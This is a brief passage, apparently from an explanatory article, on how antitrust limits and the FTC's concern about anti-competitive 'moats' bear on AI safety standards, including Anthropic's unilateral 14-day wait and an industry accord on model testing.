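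The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, voted against that withdrawal, which Felstead sees as a hopeful sign. But by the autumn, Baker Botts reports, Ferguson was warning companies not to use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would create an anti-competitive "moat" around them. The worry is reasonable, because a standard that only the richest companies can afford would leave fewer developers and protect the profits of the companies that helped write it.

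These limits most affect standards that competitors set by agreement. Anthropic decided on its 14-day wait alone, and a longer wait that Congress imposed on all developers wouldn't be an agreement between competitors either. The limits affect the accord's signatories more, because they can more safely agree on how to test their models than on when to stop training them.
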